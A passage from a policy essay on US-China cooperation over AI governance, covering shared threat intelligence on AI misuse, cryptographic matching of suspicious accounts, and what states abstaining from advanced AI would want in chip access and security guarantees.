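In the Brookings essays of February 2026, Kyle Chan proposed common guidelines and an exchange of threat intelligence, which would be a milder form of cooperation against terrorists and criminals. Each government would share with the other the type of misuse, examples of requests and answers, patterns of behaviour, the likely purpose and the people or groups involved.

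By May he had narrowed his proposal. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* he described the guidelines as nonbinding and replaced named people and groups with "categories of threat actors". That version omits the names, which are the part most useful to the police, but it would be easier to accept. For example, American companies would not want to give Beijing the name of a Uyghur activist whom China called a terrorist.

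An invented example shows what exchanging warnings could add. Of 100 people seeking help with an attack, an American service stops 90 and helps 10. The 90 then try a Chinese service, which stops half of them and helps 45, so 55 of the 100 get help. If American warnings let the Chinese service recognise and stop 60 of the 90, it would help only 15 of the remaining 30, and the total would fall to 25. The warnings would have to arrive within hours, however, and they would not stop people who download a model.

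Cryptography could protect some of the sources. Each company would use a secret number to scramble each entry on its list of suspicious accounts or payment details, then send the results to the other, which would scramble them again with its own number. The method gives the same result whichever number comes first, so an entry on both lists produces the same string. The companies could compare strings and learn which entries they shared without seeing the rest. The method misses a match if a criminal changes his details slightly. A company could also fill its list with guesses to learn whom the other was watching, so they would need to limit the length of their lists.

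Chinese and American experts disagree about how much to promise. Qi Haotian wants to start with small, separate steps on specific dangers and compares this to public health, where laboratories and governments in many countries warn each other of outbreaks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyberattacks that nobody should carry out, and agreed categories of protected infrastructure. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before talks. MacCarthy and Schonander think even shared norms are too ambitious for now and want experts to exchange only methods for testing and safeguarding models.

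MacCarthy and Schonander's approach is the easiest to start, because each country benefits from better safeguards whether or not the other adopts them. It could also provide a way, without a treaty, to act on Bessent's May promise about nonstate actors. But exchanging methods can't stop a company from choosing weaker safeguards to win customers. For models that could help kill many people, the two governments would eventually need to agree on minimum safeguards, which each could put into its own law.

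### What abstaining states would want

Zheng Lefeng's Brookings essay suggests involving the United Nations through its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Other governments would have good reason to suspect any agreement the two powers wrote alone, since they might be permanently giving up the most valuable technology in the world while the two powers kept it. Many NPT members already feel cheated on disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

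The two powers are also building rival groups. According to Xiao, some in Washington see the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. A state that dislikes the terms in one group can threaten to join the other. This gives smaller states bargaining power, but it may tempt each power to relax the rules for friendly states. The two powers could allow both groups to continue if their members accepted the same minimum rules on model weights, chips and terrorists.

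Access would be the easiest benefit to measure. If the two powers set aside 5 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips for 100 abstaining states, each state could use 10,000 chips, enough for about 20,000 agents. Buying the million chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion. The chips would stay in monitored centres, and the states would decide which hospitals, universities and companies used them.

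Governments would still worry about losing access to AI, as foreign users of Anthropic's models did in June 2026 when the US government cut them off. By July it had lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but not on the more capable Mythos 5, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The International Atomic Energy Agency partly addresses a similar worry about reactor fuel with a bank in Kazakhstan. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which a qualifying state can buy if its normal supply fails. An AI equivalent would be a group of data centres in neutral countries, running approved models that neither power could switch off alone.

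States have reason to doubt security promises. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programmes and was overthrown in 2011 by rebels with NATO air support. North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. The two powers could promise not to use superintelligence against states that abstained from it, but those states would probably trust help they could see more, such as repaired software, secure networks and stocks of medicine.

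American allies would want more in return for abstaining than other states would, because they could build advanced AI themselves and have their own enemies. Washington could offer to defend South Korea or Japan with its best systems, but Seoul might fear that an American president would withhold them in a crisis, and Beijing might regard shared control as proliferation. One possible answer, modelled on the compromise of the 1960s, is for the United States to run its systems on allied soil and let allies help plan their use, while Washington keeps the weights and the final decision. China could do the same for its partners.

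Giving other states a voice in the rules would mean the two powers lose some control. They would not let 100 other states decide what American or Chinese laboratories may build. But they could let those states run the access fund, share in appointing inspectors and vote on changes to their own obligations. The two powers could also be required to report, at a review every two years, what they had given and how they had restrained themselves.

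Abstaining states may stop believing in the bargain before any of them formally leaves. They might stockpile chips, bring home researchers from foreign laboratories or delay inspections a few weeks at a time. If close allies of either power do this first and that power makes excuses for them, other states will have little reason to keep their promises.
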